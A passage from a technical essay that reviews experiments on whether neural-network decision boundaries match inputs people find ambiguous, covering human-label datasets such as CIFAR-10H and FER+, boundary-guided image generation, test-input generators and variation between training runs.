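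The same can happen in the example with faint features. A classifier that ignores the visible feature is right 97.7% of the time, barely less than the best possible, but its boundary is at S = 0, where an input whose visible feature is plus is 90% likely to belong to the plus class. The experiments with altered images show that networks use predictive patterns, but don't show that networks weight them correctly. In Richardson and Weiss's synthetic faces, the network's nearby boundary points were not ambiguous under the true distribution, which takes every pattern into account.

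### Ambiguous on whose evidence

P(y|x) gives the class probabilities for an observer who uses everything in the input x. A person uses only part of it, g(x), so their probabilities are P(y|g(x)). Both distributions are facts about the data, and the same input can be ambiguous under one and clear under the other. The reverse of the earlier tie occurs if a smudge hides the visible feature. A person then has no evidence about the class, but at S = 20 the faint features still make plus 99.97% likely.

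When people unanimously label an image "cat", the image is clear on the evidence they use, but it may still be ambiguous given patterns that only the network detects. Anyone who uses such patterns to explain a strange boundary point needs to show that the patterns predict the labels of new, unaltered images and are strong enough to offset the evidence people see.

Human judgement is the right standard when the label means what people would call the input. Faint patterns may then help predict people's answer, but they add no information about the label once that answer is known. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, adopt this standard by defining the correct label of an altered image as the one a person would probably give. On CIFAR-10, they find that changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value leave that label unchanged, while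 changes of up to 32/255 often alter it. They do not require the classifier to give any particular answer for images that nobody could label.

Visible features are also the better guide when someone may have tampered with the input. The true label distribution describes untampered inputs, in which faint features vary with the label. If an attacker can shift each faint feature by 0.4, their sum is no longer reliable, but the visible feature still matches the label 90% of the time.

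Ordinary changes in conditions can have a similar effect. On the tissue images of Mouton and colleagues, networks that could use any pattern reached 89% accuracy, while networks trained to rely on robust patterns reached 76%. After blurring, added noise and similar changes, accuracy fell to 25% for the first group and 46% for the second. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that fragile patterns can mislead ordinary networks even on some unaltered photographs.

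If a biopsy determines the label and the scans keep coming from the same machines, a faint pattern that predicts the biopsy result is evidence, even if no radiologist can see it. So a scan that every radiologist reads the same way may still be ambiguous.

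## Whether ambiguous inputs lie near the boundary

The three views lead to different predictions about a digit that people read both as a 3 and as a 5. If the boundary marks ambiguous inputs, a network should give 3 and 5 nearly equal scores, and its output margin should shrink as people's votes approach a tie. If the boundary near ordinary images is mostly an artefact, the ambiguous digit may lie close to it, but clear digits do too, and the scores should vary with the architecture and the training run. If the network uses patterns that people do not see, its high confidence on a digit that people disagree about can be justified. Its answers should then be right about as often as its confidence implies, even where people do no better than chance.

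To test these predictions, researchers must identify ambiguous inputs without using the network being tested. They can collect labels from many people for each input or create deliberately ambiguous inputs.

### Votes and constructed images

*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 judgments of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The judgments came from 2,571 paid participants, with between 47 and 63 for each image. The researchers chose CIFAR-10 partly for its low resolution, because people make so few errors on sharp images that a modest number of judgments reveals little. Each participant sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten labels around the picture, as quickly and accurately as possible. An obvious image appeared every 20 trials as an attention check, and the researchers excluded the 14 people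 who scored below 75% on these checks, which meant missing at least three of the ten.

FER+ is a set of about 35,000 small grey photographs of faces, with eight possible emotion labels. In *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution*, Barsoum, Zhang and colleagues (2016) at first stopped collecting labels for a face once two people agreed. The label quality was too low, so they asked ten people about every face. In a check on 10,000 faces, the majority label from three people matched the majority label from all ten only 46% of the time. With seven people, it matched a little over 80% of the time. A second group of ten would presumably not always reach the same majority as the first. Each person also had to pick a single emotion, so people who see the same mixture of happiness and surprise in a face can still vote differently.

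Weiss and colleagues took the other approach with AmbiGuess, which they used to make their ambiguous images of digits and clothing. For each pair of classes, they train autoencoders only on images of those two classes. Each autoencoder compresses an image into a code of two numbers and rebuilds the image from it. A discriminator network helps push the codes of the two classes into separate clusters with nearly empty space between them. Codes from that space produce images with features of both classes. Leaving out the other classes matters because, in an autoencoder trained on all ten digits, some codes between the 0s and the 7s can produce 4s.

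The discriminator also supplies a probabilistic label, such as 55% for 3 and 45% for 8, based on how well a code fits each cluster. The label therefore also comes from a network, though not the one under test. It depends on where the code lies between two clusters that the researchers positioned, not on how often writers draw such a shape when they mean a 3 or an 8. Weiss and colleagues did not test the images on a panel of people. They looked through 300 images from each dataset and judged only a few digits bad, such as a supposed mixture of 0 and 1 that most people would read as a 0. They concede that realistic ambiguity is impossible between most clothing classes, where the method mainly overlays one item on another.

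### Unanimous networks and divided people

Singh and Pakrashi fine-tuned eight pretrained networks from three families (ResNet, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3) on each task. Each training image had one label, the original label for CIFAR-10 and the majority vote for FER+. They then sorted the test images into four profiles by whether the people all agreed and whether the networks all agreed.

| People | Networks | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
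|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | Unanimous | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| Unanimous | Divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| Divided | Unanimous | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| Divided | Divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

On half of the CIFAR-10H images and a third of the faces, all eight networks gave the same answer even though people disagreed. Singh and Pakrashi consider these the most worrying cases, because a system that flags images for human review only when its models give different answers would never flag them.

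They also ranked the images by the entropy of each network's softmax probabilities and compared this with the ranking by the entropy of the votes, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For individual networks, ρ was between 0.24 and 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and between 0.42 and 0.55 on FER+. Averaging the entropy over all eight networks gave 0.36 and 0.57, while ranking the images by how much the networks' answers differed gave only 0.32 and 0.42.

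Finally, Singh and Pakrashi kept only the images on which the networks' average confidence (the highest softmax probability) was above 95%. These made up 84% of CIFAR-10H and 49% of FER+. The networks almost never disagreed about these images, but people still did, with an average normalised vote entropy of 0.057 on CIFAR-10H and 0.156 on FER+. The researchers conclude that model uncertainty largely fails to track human ambiguity.

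### What a single dissenting vote is worth

The four profiles count a CIFAR-10H image as divided if one voter in about 51 disagrees with the rest. Suppose that every image were clear and that each voter clicked a wrong label 2% of the time. Then 0.98^51, or 36%, of the images would get a unanimous vote and the other 64% would count as divided, which is almost exactly what happened. Slips cannot explain all the disagreement, since the dissenting votes often go to a similar class, such as dog for a cat or horse for a deer. But we can infer almost nothing from the share of divided images about how many are ambiguous. Weiss and colleagues used a stricter cut-off of 0.25, under which 51 votes for two classes would have to split 31–20 or more evenly for an image to qualify.

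More of the disagreement about the faces in FER+ is probably real. Each face received ten votes, so people would have to slip about 12% of the time to make 72% of clear faces look contested. Barsoum and colleagues still worried about stray votes, so they discarded outliers before training. Their stated rule resets emotions that voters chose "less than once", which would remove nothing, so they presumably meant emotions with a single vote.

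The networks' answers mostly matched the majority human answer. On 5,044 CIFAR-10H images, people disagreed but the networks agreed. The networks' shared answer was wrong on 8 of these, judged by test labels that Singh and Pakrashi describe as majority votes. On FER+, it was wrong on 103 of 1,195 such images. When the networks also disagreed, most of them got 36% of the faces wrong.

The confidence threshold also works better than Singh and Pakrashi suggest. The normalised entropy of people's votes was two to three times as high for images below the threshold as for those above it. Above the threshold, it averaged 0.057 on CIFAR-10H, where one dissenter among 51 voters gives 0.042 and two who choose the same class give 0.072. On FER+ it averaged 0.156, the same as for one dissenter in ten. The averages over all images were 0.075 and 0.247, from which I calculate averages below the threshold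 of about 0.17 for CIFAR-10H and 0.33 for FER+. The FER+ figure is as high as for an even split between two emotions.

The profiles show the same pattern, with networks disagreeing more often on images that people disagreed about. On CIFAR-10H, the networks disagreed on 7% of the images on which people were unanimous and 22% of the others. On FER+, the figures were 19% and 54%. However, the CIFAR-10H images on which all eight networks agreed covered the full range of human disagreement, so some strongly contested images got the same answer from every network.

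None of this measures distance to the boundary, and in pixel space nearly all photographs, clear or ambiguous, are close to an ordinary network's boundary. The study tests the more useful claim that ambiguous images have smaller output margins than clear ones. It finds that they tend to, though the relationship is loose.

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*. They compared six ways of estimating a network's uncertainty, including averaging over an ensemble and recalibrating the probabilities after training. Five of them had linear (Pearson) correlations with vote entropy of 0.21 to 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.30 to 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with added noise. The sixth had correlations of 0.06 and 0.02, respectively. On CIFAR-N, another set of human labels for CIFAR images, every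 correlation was below 0.01.

Mendes and colleagues interpret this as no clear correlation. That is too strong for the first two datasets, where the correlations were weak but statistically significant. The last two datasets have only about four to six votes per image. If a fifth of all people would reject the usual label, five voters will still be unanimous about a third of the time. Even if a network predicted the true vote shares exactly, its predictions would correlate imperfectly with such small samples. This makes the near-zero result on CIFAR-N hard to interpret, though noise in the votes may not fully explain it.

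### Ambiguous images made to order

Images constructed to be ambiguous avoid the problem of relying on votes from only a few people. Weiss and colleagues tested four network architectures on 10,000 ambiguous images of digits and 10,000 of clothing. They trained each architecture once on ordinary images alone and once on a mixture that included 20,000 ambiguous images from AmbiGuess. They mainly measured how often the two classes with the highest predicted probabilities were the two that the image was meant to combine. Two classes picked at random from the ten would match about 2% of the time.

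| Task | Training images | Right two classes on top | Entropy on ambiguous images | Entropy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Ordinary only | 32% | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Digits | Ordinary and ambiguous | 95% | 1.22 | 0.15 |
| Clothing | Ordinary only | 14% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Clothing | Ordinary and ambiguous | 87% | 1.33 | 0.35 |

The entropies appear to be in bits, so an even split between two classes would have an entropy of 1. Even networks trained without ambiguous images were much less certain about them than about ordinary ones. But for two thirds of the ambiguous digits and six sevenths of the ambiguous clothing images, at least one of the network's two most probable classes was wrong. For example, a digit halfway between 3 and 8 might lie near a boundary with 5 rather than the one between 3 and 8.

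The low figures of 32% and 14% may partly reflect the unfamiliar look of the generated images, many of which are overlays, and not only their ambiguity. Adding 20,000 ambiguous images to the training set makes that look familiar, but it also teaches the network which classes each kind of mixture combines. The rise to 95% therefore shows what a network can learn, but not how much of the original failure was due to unfamiliarity. A better control would add clear 3s and 8s generated by the same autoencoders, which would make the style familiar without training the network on ambiguous images.

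Results on ambiguous digits also differed widely between architectures. After ordinary training, a small convolutional network, a DenseNet and a ResNet-50 all classified 99% of ordinary digits correctly. On ambiguous digits, the small network ranked the right two classes highest 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the DenseNet and 21% for the ResNet-50. The DenseNet was also far more certain, with an average entropy of 0.31, about that of a 94–6 split. Networks with nearly identical accuracy on ordinary digits can evidently behave very differently on inputs between them, as the artefact view predicts. After training on the mixture, the DenseNet ranked the right two classes highest almost every time, with an entropy of 0.96.

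A network that gives 97% to 3 and 2% to 8 passes because it ranks the right two classes highest, even though they are far from tied. The measure is therefore best read together with the entropy.

### Where a duck becomes a rabbit

A third kind of experiment changes an image gradually to find where people and networks switch answers. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, did this with ducks and rabbits. The image generator Stable Diffusion converts a text prompt into a list of numbers before it draws, so they could give it a weighted average of the numbers for "a duck" and "a rabbit". They made 300 images, using five mixtures from 30% to 70% rabbit, six settings of the guidance scale (how strictly the generator follows the prompt) and ten random starting points for each combination. Nineteen people saw each image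 for half a second, then chose between "duck" and "rabbit".

The eight classifiers had learned the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The researchers averaged each classifier's probabilities over two duck classes and over three rabbit classes, and rescaled the two averages so that they added up to one. For people and classifiers alike, they then fitted the curve

P(rabbit) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α − PSE))),

with a small allowance for random slips. Here α is the share of rabbit in the mixture and β sets how steep the curve is. PSE, the point of subjective equality, is the mixture at which both answers are equally likely.

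People's point of subjective equality was between 0.47 and 0.49, depending on the guidance scale. The classifiers' was between 0.36 and 0.46, so they switched to "rabbit" at a lower proportion of rabbit, and most of their curves were steeper. At a guidance scale of 7.5, people were evenly divided at 48% rabbit. The curve for ResNet-50, one of the classifiers, gives "rabbit" a probability of roughly 80% to 87% at that mixture. A more precise figure isn't possible because many of the paper's steepness estimates lie outside their own confidence intervals.

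Seven of the eight classifiers made no mistakes telling ducks from rabbits on 120 images generated from the pure prompts, and the eighth made one. The size of the shift depended on the animals. With elephants and rabbits, the classifiers' switching points ranged from 0.44 to 0.53 and people's from 0.48 to 0.53.

The point of subjective equality describes a set of images and can be misleading about any one of them. If five of the ten images made from one mixture are obvious ducks and the other five are obvious rabbits, half of the answers will be "rabbit" although no image is ambiguous. Comparing the 19 votes on each image with the classifiers' probabilities for the same image would settle this, but Hu and colleagues report only the fitted curves. Their method also ignores the other 995 classes, so where duck and rabbit tie, the classifier's actual answer could be another class. Showing each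 image for only half a second may also have made people's curves shallower. The experiment does show that the average switching points differ, by at most about a tenth of the way from duck to rabbit, but it is weaker evidence about how networks treat a single ambiguous picture.

### Sentences that divide readers

The text dataset ChaosNLI has more votes per item, with 100 people's answers for each of 3,113 sentence pairs. The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a classifier on the majority answers and compared the entropy of its predictions with the entropy of the votes on 467 pairs it had not been trained on. The linear correlation was 0.487, about twice what Mendes and colleagues found for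 photographs. The larger number of votes per item may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ.

Kohli's results also help to rule out overconfidence as the explanation for the weak correlations. Networks trained on single labels tend to be overconfident, but correcting this by dividing all scores by a constant raised the correlation only to 0.491. Training on the full vote shares raised it to 0.643, so the sentences contain information about ambiguity that the majority-trained classifier did not use.

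Large language models show a similar but less consistent pattern. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people from a pool of 21 judge each of 225 statements, once against a caption and once against the photograph it described. They gave the same tasks to 13 models that accept both text and images. They measured human uncertainty by the entropy of the five votes, which are again very few, and by how unsure people said they were. Across both measures, the median rank correlation between human uncertainty and the models' entropy was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs.

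People rated their own confidence from 1 to 6, averaging 5.4 when all five agreed and about 4.7 when they split three to two. So people can disagree about an item without being very unsure of their answers. A model that answers like one typical reader can be confident about such an item, even though its probabilities poorly estimate how a group would vote.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports the ambiguity view more strongly. It compares each language model's answers to the same text under 64 prompts. For most models, the answers varied substantially more on texts that human coders disagreed about. This variation is closer to a measure of distance from the boundary than confidence is, because the prompt is part of the model's input, and an answer that switches when the prompt changes is not far from a boundary. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) reports that language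 models' probabilities can also reflect how much annotators agree, though the strength of this relationship depends on the model and the dataset.

The probabilities are harder to interpret for models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave seven such models one another's reasoning on ChaosNLI problems. The choice of reasoning text explained about 99% of the variation in accuracy, but at most 22% of the variation in how closely the probabilities matched people's votes. Most of that second variation depended on the model that read the text. The final answer therefore follows whatever reasoning the model happens to have produced. A problem is near the boundary, in one sense, if a second attempt would lead to different reasoning and a different answer, but the probabilities after one attempt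 may not show this.

### An experiment that could decide

These results favour a weak form of the ambiguity view. On CIFAR-10H, FER+ and ChaosNLI, networks are on average less certain where people disagree more, which would be surprising if their boundaries were unrelated to ambiguity. The results contradict the strong form, which holds that a network's scores are tied wherever people's votes are tied. Eight networks give the same answer for some strongly contested images, and equally accurate networks treat the same ambiguous digits very differently.

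These studies barely test the view that networks follow patterns people do not see, because they compare the networks' uncertainty with people's votes. If a network is confident about an image that divides people, the votes alone cannot show whether it is using better evidence or is overconfident. Distinguishing the two requires a label from another source, such as the digit the writer meant or a biopsy result.

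Suppose researchers collected 200 handwritten digits that split at least 50 readers about evenly between 3 and 5, and knew which digit each writer had meant. Suppose also that a network's average confidence on these images was 95%. If it classified 190 correctly, the images would contain evidence that the readers had missed, and would be ambiguous only to people. If it classified only 100 correctly, its confidence would be unfounded. Repeating the test with networks trained from different starting weights would help explain such a failure, because confident answers that change between training runs cannot all reflect real patterns in the digits.

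Researchers could use the same ambiguous digits to test whether ambiguous inputs lie closer to the boundary than clear ones. They would measure each digit's distance from the boundary, allowing only changes that keep it looking like handwriting, and compare the results with those for clear 3s and 5s. If they allowed any change, the distances might be short for clear and ambiguous digits alike, and they would learn little from the comparison.

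## Whether people find inputs on the boundary ambiguous

Even if every digit that people read two ways lay on a network's decision boundary, most of the boundary could still consist of other inputs. To find out what the boundary consists of, researchers collect inputs that lie on it and ask people what they see.

Weiss and colleagues looked through the 300 MNIST test images with the highest predictive entropy and picked out 18 (6%) as possibly ambiguous. They considered only a few of those clearly ambiguous. They judged the images themselves and did not mix in digits that the network classified confidently. More lenient judges might have picked twice as many, but they are unlikely to have picked most of the 300.

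The check also covers less of the boundary than it seems to. Using another classifier, Booth and colleagues found only a dozen near-ties in the same test set. If the classifier here was similar, most of the 300 images were not near a tie. Too few real images lie near the boundary for us to learn much about it from them, so later studies generate images instead.

### Steering an image generator to the boundary

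Wei and colleagues, who hypothesise that networks and people share perceptual boundaries, ran the largest such study. Their diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a digit appears. After every step, they also nudge the image in the direction that lowers a second loss, which depends on the classifiers under study. They used two versions of this loss:

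- Uncertainty guidance uses one classifier. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives two chosen digits, such as 3 and 7, a probability of 50% each.
- Controversial guidance uses two classifiers. The loss is lowest when the first confidently answers "3" and the second confidently answers "7".

The researchers used another network to keep the images recognizable as digits. In a preliminary experiment, 276 people had judged whether generated images were digits, and the network was trained to predict the share who would say yes. The researchers used its predictions to steer the generator and then discarded images that scored below 0.5. They also required both digits to have a probability above 40% under uncertainty guidance, and each classifier to give its own digit a probability above 90% under controversial guidance.

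Half of the images therefore lie between the two classifiers' boundaries, not on either one. Both networks classify these images with high confidence but give different answers, so at least one must be wrong if the digit is clear.

The researchers recruited 400 people to identify 500 images each, with ten buttons and no time limit. They excluded 154 who did badly on easy check images, which left 246 people, 116,715 trials and 19,943 images. They then sorted the images by how many people had chosen the two intended digits:

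| Outcome | Share choosing either intended digit | Share choosing the less popular of the two |
|---|---|---|
| Success | at least 80% | at least 10% |
| Bias | at least 80% | below 10% |
| Failure | below 80% | any |

Successes and biased outcomes together made up nearly 80% of the images, which Wei and colleagues take as evidence that their method guided people's answers effectively. But people were divided only on the successes. In a biased outcome under uncertainty guidance, the network rated 3 and 7 about equally likely, while nearly everyone saw, say, a 3. The network misjudged an image that was clear to people, so this outcome counts against the hypothesis.

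Bias was probably the more common outcome. The success rate was above 35% for the best pairs of digits, such as 1 and 7 or 4 and 9, and below 3% for the worst, such as 1 and 8 or 7 and 8. In about half of the images, the entropy of people's answers was close to zero.

Even the images counted as successes include many that few people would call ambiguous. Each image received about six answers, and a 5–1 split was enough to count as a success. If 95% of all people would read an image as a 3 and 5% as a 7, at least one of six readers will answer "7" about 26% of the time. Weiss and colleagues used two stricter cut-offs for their generated images. A 5–1 split fails both, a 4–2 split passes only the looser one, and a 3–3 split passes both. Six people can also agree by chance about an image that would divide a larger group.

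Images made with controversial guidance divided people more often than images made with uncertainty guidance, so confident disagreement between two networks was a better sign of an ambiguous digit than uncertainty in one. Still, many of the controversial images must have looked more like one digit than the other, because people chose the digit intended for CORnet or VGG, two convolutional networks, nearly 60% of the time, but the digit intended for a logistic regression model only about 20% of the time.

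### Whether the network or the generator finds the ambiguity

The rank correlation between the entropy of the VGG network's probabilities and the entropy of people's answers was only 0.08. If people and networks shared boundaries, it should be much higher, because the network would be least certain about the images that divide people most. Six answers per image make a noisy measure, but noise is not the main explanation, since the same network reached 0.74 after training on people's answers. Most of the images were made for other networks' boundaries, so the low correlation also means that an image that is difficult for one network and for people may be easy for another network.

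The generator may be much of the reason the method produced so many images that people disagreed about. It had learned what handwritten digits look like, and an image that must look like handwriting while pushing a classifier towards both 4 and 9 is likely to be a shape between the two. When Wei and colleagues steered images towards the boundary without this prior, the results were mostly noise, and people's answers were nearly random.

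Random answers also have high entropy. With ten buttons and no option for "not a digit", people who see static will spread their votes widely, even though the image is invalid rather than ambiguous. The legibility filter and the failure category partly address this problem. Measuring the boundary's contribution would require a comparison with digits from the same generator that passed the same filter but were made without a classifier. Wei and colleagues did not make that comparison, so their results show that people disagree about some legible boundary images, but not that they disagree because the images are on the boundary.

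The same group, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), extended the method to faces in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*. They generated 1,678 faces meant to mix two of six emotions, such as anger and fear. People saw each face for 200 milliseconds and picked one emotion. After exclusions, there were 22,450 answers from 66 people, or about 13 per face. Success was defined more strictly this time, with each of the two emotions needing more than 25% of the answers and both together needing more than 60%. Success and bias again added up to nearly 80%, and people disagreed at least a little about the vast majority of the faces.

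It is hard to say how much of this disagreement comes from the boundary. People also disagreed about 72% of the ordinary faces in FER+, and Deng and colleagues included no ordinary faces for comparison. Their filter also did not require the two intended emotions to tie. It kept a face if the network's activation for each emotion was higher than for 75% of real photographs, even if one activation was well above the other. Before one of their networks was trained on people's answers, the entropy of its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the entropy of people's answers, which is better than for digits but weak.

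### Digits from software tests

Software engineers look for boundary inputs because a program is most likely to fail at the edges of what it can handle. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, argue that a good classifier should start to fail only where digits become unrecognisable or turn into other digits, so one that fails on digits people can read has a defect.

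Their tool, DeepJanus, converts a handwritten digit into a drawing made of smooth curves and shifts the points that control the curves. An evolutionary algorithm searches for pairs of nearly identical drawings, one classified correctly and the other not. The researchers ran the tool on two versions of a network, one with 99.1% accuracy and one with 84.3% that they had trained badly on purpose. They then showed people the misclassified drawing from each pair.

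| Network | Read as the original digit | Average confidence in those readings (−2 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 69 of 90 | 0.46 |
| Badly trained | 82 of 90 | 1.52 |

Digits on the accurate network's frontier were clearly harder to read. In a second test, two people compared one digit from each network's frontier. When they agreed on which was easier to read, it came from the badly trained network 95% of the time. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern under uncertainty guidance. Their most accurate model, CORnet, produced the most successes, and their least accurate, logistic regression, produced the fewest. Better training seems to move at least this part of the boundary towards digits that people find difficult.

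But even for the accurate network, people read 77% of the misclassified digits as the original digit. The remaining 23% are not necessarily ambiguous. Only one person saw each digit, so we can't tell whether a digit that got a different answer could be read either way, was a clear example of another digit, or was a scribble. The low average confidence suggests that many of the digits were hard to read, including those that people got right.

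A later comparison shows how much the result depends on what a test generator is allowed to change. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, ran five generators on images of the digit 5, taken from MNIST and from photographs of house numbers, and kept the outputs that a network no longer classified as a 5. Two of 220 people judged each image. An image was valid if people recognised it as some digit, and the table gives the share of valid images in which they still saw a 5.

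| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz | pixels | 99% | 50% |
| DeepXplore | pixels | 92% | 79% |
| DeepJanus | curves of the drawing | 93% | 9% |
| SINVAD | the code of a generative model | 58% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | early layers of a generative model | 54% | 46% |

When a network stops classifying an altered image of a 5 as a 5, it has made a real mistake if people still see a 5, but its new answer may be correct if they see another digit. Almost all the misclassified handwritten digits that DLFuzz produced were real mistakes. Four in ten of those from SINVAD were not, because its search had turned the 5 into something else while crossing the boundary.

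None of these figures measures ambiguity, though. The researchers discarded an image if the two people disagreed about whether it showed a digit at all. This removed between a quarter and a third of the house numbers, probably including many of the hardest to read. DeepJanus also preserved handwritten digits better here than in the earlier study, perhaps because the comparison used only 5s and left out contested images.

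An image can be valid without being ambiguous. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) counts a misclassified image as valid if people recognise it as part of the input domain, so a clear 5 is valid. An image can also be unlike anything in the training data and still be easy to read. Two automatic checks that compare images with the training data accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, while people accepted 81%.

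*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a more recent tool that directly targets inputs for which two classes are about equally probable. It takes the class that the classifier ranks second for an image, generates an example of that class, and mixes features of the two images until the classifier gives both classes nearly equal probabilities. The generator has separate layers for shape, texture and colour, so the mixture need not look like one image laid over the other. In tests on five image collections, Mimicry got closer to equal probabilities than DeepJanus and SINVAD did, and people judged more of its images valid.

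In that study, people could tick every class they recognised in an image. This suits the question better than forcing a single choice, because one person can report both a 5 and a 6. But Weißl and colleagues then add the share of people who saw the original class to the share who saw the other class. An image that everyone reads as a plain 5 can score as high on this total as one that splits people evenly between 5 and 6, so the total has the same weakness as adding success and bias.

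### Small changes that sway people

Several experiments have found that the adversarial changes that fool networks also affect people, even though adversarial examples are the boundary points that people are least expected to find ambiguous.

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that image changes designed to fool several networks also made people more likely to choose the wrong class when they saw an image for less than a tenth of a second. The images may have been ambiguous at a glimpse, but this does not mean they are ambiguous to someone with more time to look.

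Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose more often than chance the version that had been altered to make networks more likely to classify it as a cat, even when the changes were very small. People evidently share some of the networks' sensitivity to faint patterns.

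But a change to a picture can slightly shift people's choices without making the picture ambiguous. Suppose that 55% of people pick the version of a vase that was pushed towards "cat". In a standard model of such choices, where a viewer's evidence of a cat in each picture has normally distributed noise, the two versions then differ by only 0.18 standard deviations. If the vase was originally three standard deviations short of looking like a cat, the chance that someone would call it a cat rises from 0.13% to 0.24%. The experiment can detect such a small effect because people compare the two versions. If they were asked what the picture showed, practically everyone would still say a vase.

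In *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* (2023), Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo looked for changes large enough to alter how people categorise an image. Small changes computed with ordinary networks had no noticeable effect, but changes of limited size computed with adversarially trained networks often altered people's answers. This need not conflict with the previous experiment, since an effect too weak to change how people categorise an image can still be detected when they compare two versions of it.

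For an ordinary network, the boundary points closest to a photograph are almost never ambiguous to people. For an adversarially trained network, a search can reach images that people categorise differently from the original photograph. If people's answers change gradually along the path from the photograph to such an image, some images on that path must divide them. But the network's classification may change earlier or later than people's answers do, so its boundary point may not be one of those images.

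### One starting image, several searches

Most of these studies differ in their networks, images and questions as well as in their search methods, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the search. One experiment varied only the search method. It used SINVAD (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2020), a tool that searches among the codes of a variational autoencoder instead of among pixels. At first, Kang et al. judged only by eye whether the resulting images looked realistic and lay between two classes.

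*Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* (Kang, Feldt and Yoo, 2024) then tested this with about 300 people for digits and 300 for letters. The researchers started from 100 real images in each set. For each one, they used SINVAD to find an image on the network's boundary and noted the two classes that met there. They also used two standard adversarial attacks, which change pixels directly, to reach the boundary between the same two classes from the same starting image. People rated from 1 to 5 how much each image resembled each of the two classes. The confusion score was 5 minus the difference between the two ratings, so a clear 7 scores 1 and an image that looks equally like a 7 and a 9 scores 5.

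SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four versions, including the unaltered original, for 55% of the digits and 58% of the letters, compared with the 25% expected by chance. People also took slightly longer over its digits, averaging 7.2 seconds compared with 6.1 for real ones. The ratings for the two classes added up to about 6 for every method, as they did for real images. Noise would have received low ratings for both classes, so the images were not just noise.

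So with the same network, starting image and pair of classes, the boundary points were more ambiguous when the search stayed among realistic images. The effect was moderate. A random score for SINVAD is higher than a random score for the more confusing of the two attacks about 63% of the time for digits and 65% for letters, counting ties as half. The starting image also mattered, since a few of the real digits and letters were so unclear that people rated them more confusing than any altered version.

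The choice of classes matters at least as much. When Kang and colleagues used SINVAD to turn one digit into another specified digit, it succeeded in 975 of 1,000 attempts from 9 to 4, but in only 166 of 1,000 from 7 to 6. Wei and colleagues also found that 4 and 9 was among the easiest pairs to mix. There are many more plausible shapes between a 4 and a 9 than between a 7 and a 6. A search limited to realistic images mostly finds boundary points where such shapes exist, while a search through pixels can reach almost any class without passing through a plausible intermediate shape.

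People are therefore most likely to disagree about a boundary point when the network is accurate, the classes on either side are similar, and the search that found the point stayed within realistic images. Even then, many of the points are clear to people. An image made by slightly changing the pixels of a clear image nearly always stays clear, even when the network scores both classes equally.

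## Whether separately trained models draw the same boundary

Training the same network several times tests the three views without human judges. Each run starts from different random weights and sees the training images in a different order. If the task or a pattern in the data determines where two classes tie, the boundary should end up in much the same place every time, but it should vary between runs wherever the data don't constrain it.

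In the tilted-line example, the boundary was x1 + 10·x2 = 0. The 10 was the network's starting weight, which training left unchanged because x2 is 0 in every real input. A second run that started with −10 would classify every real input the same way, but at (1, −0.15) the first run gives class 1 and the second gives class 2. If every run started with 10, they would all agree on the same arbitrary line. Agreement between runs therefore can't prove that a boundary point is ambiguous, since the runs may share a bias.

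Disagreement doesn't prove that the boundary is an artefact either. In the bell-curve example, models with boundaries at −0.2 and 0.2 have the same error rate, 16.3%, but give different answers to 9.7% of inputs. All of these inputs are ambiguous, with a probability of class 2 between 40% and 60%. The implications of disagreement depend on which inputs the runs disagree about, including whether those inputs are real, lie between real ones or lie far from all of them.

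### Real inputs

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, trained the same network ten times on each of several datasets and counted how often two runs classified a test image differently. The last two columns separate the images that one of the two runs classified correctly from those it misclassified.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Different answers, all images | Correct images | Incorrect images |
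|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 53.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 11.4% | 68.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 15.2% | 5.9% | 44.8% |

The answers change mostly where a run was wrong, but the runs share far more errors than chance would produce. If two CIFAR-10 runs made their errors independently, both would be wrong on about 0.4% of images, but the table implies 3.6%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the second run chose the same wrong class for 55% of the images the first run got wrong. Something in the images, the labels or the architecture must cause these repeated errors. It could be a misleading pattern, a wrong test label or a photograph that shows two objects.

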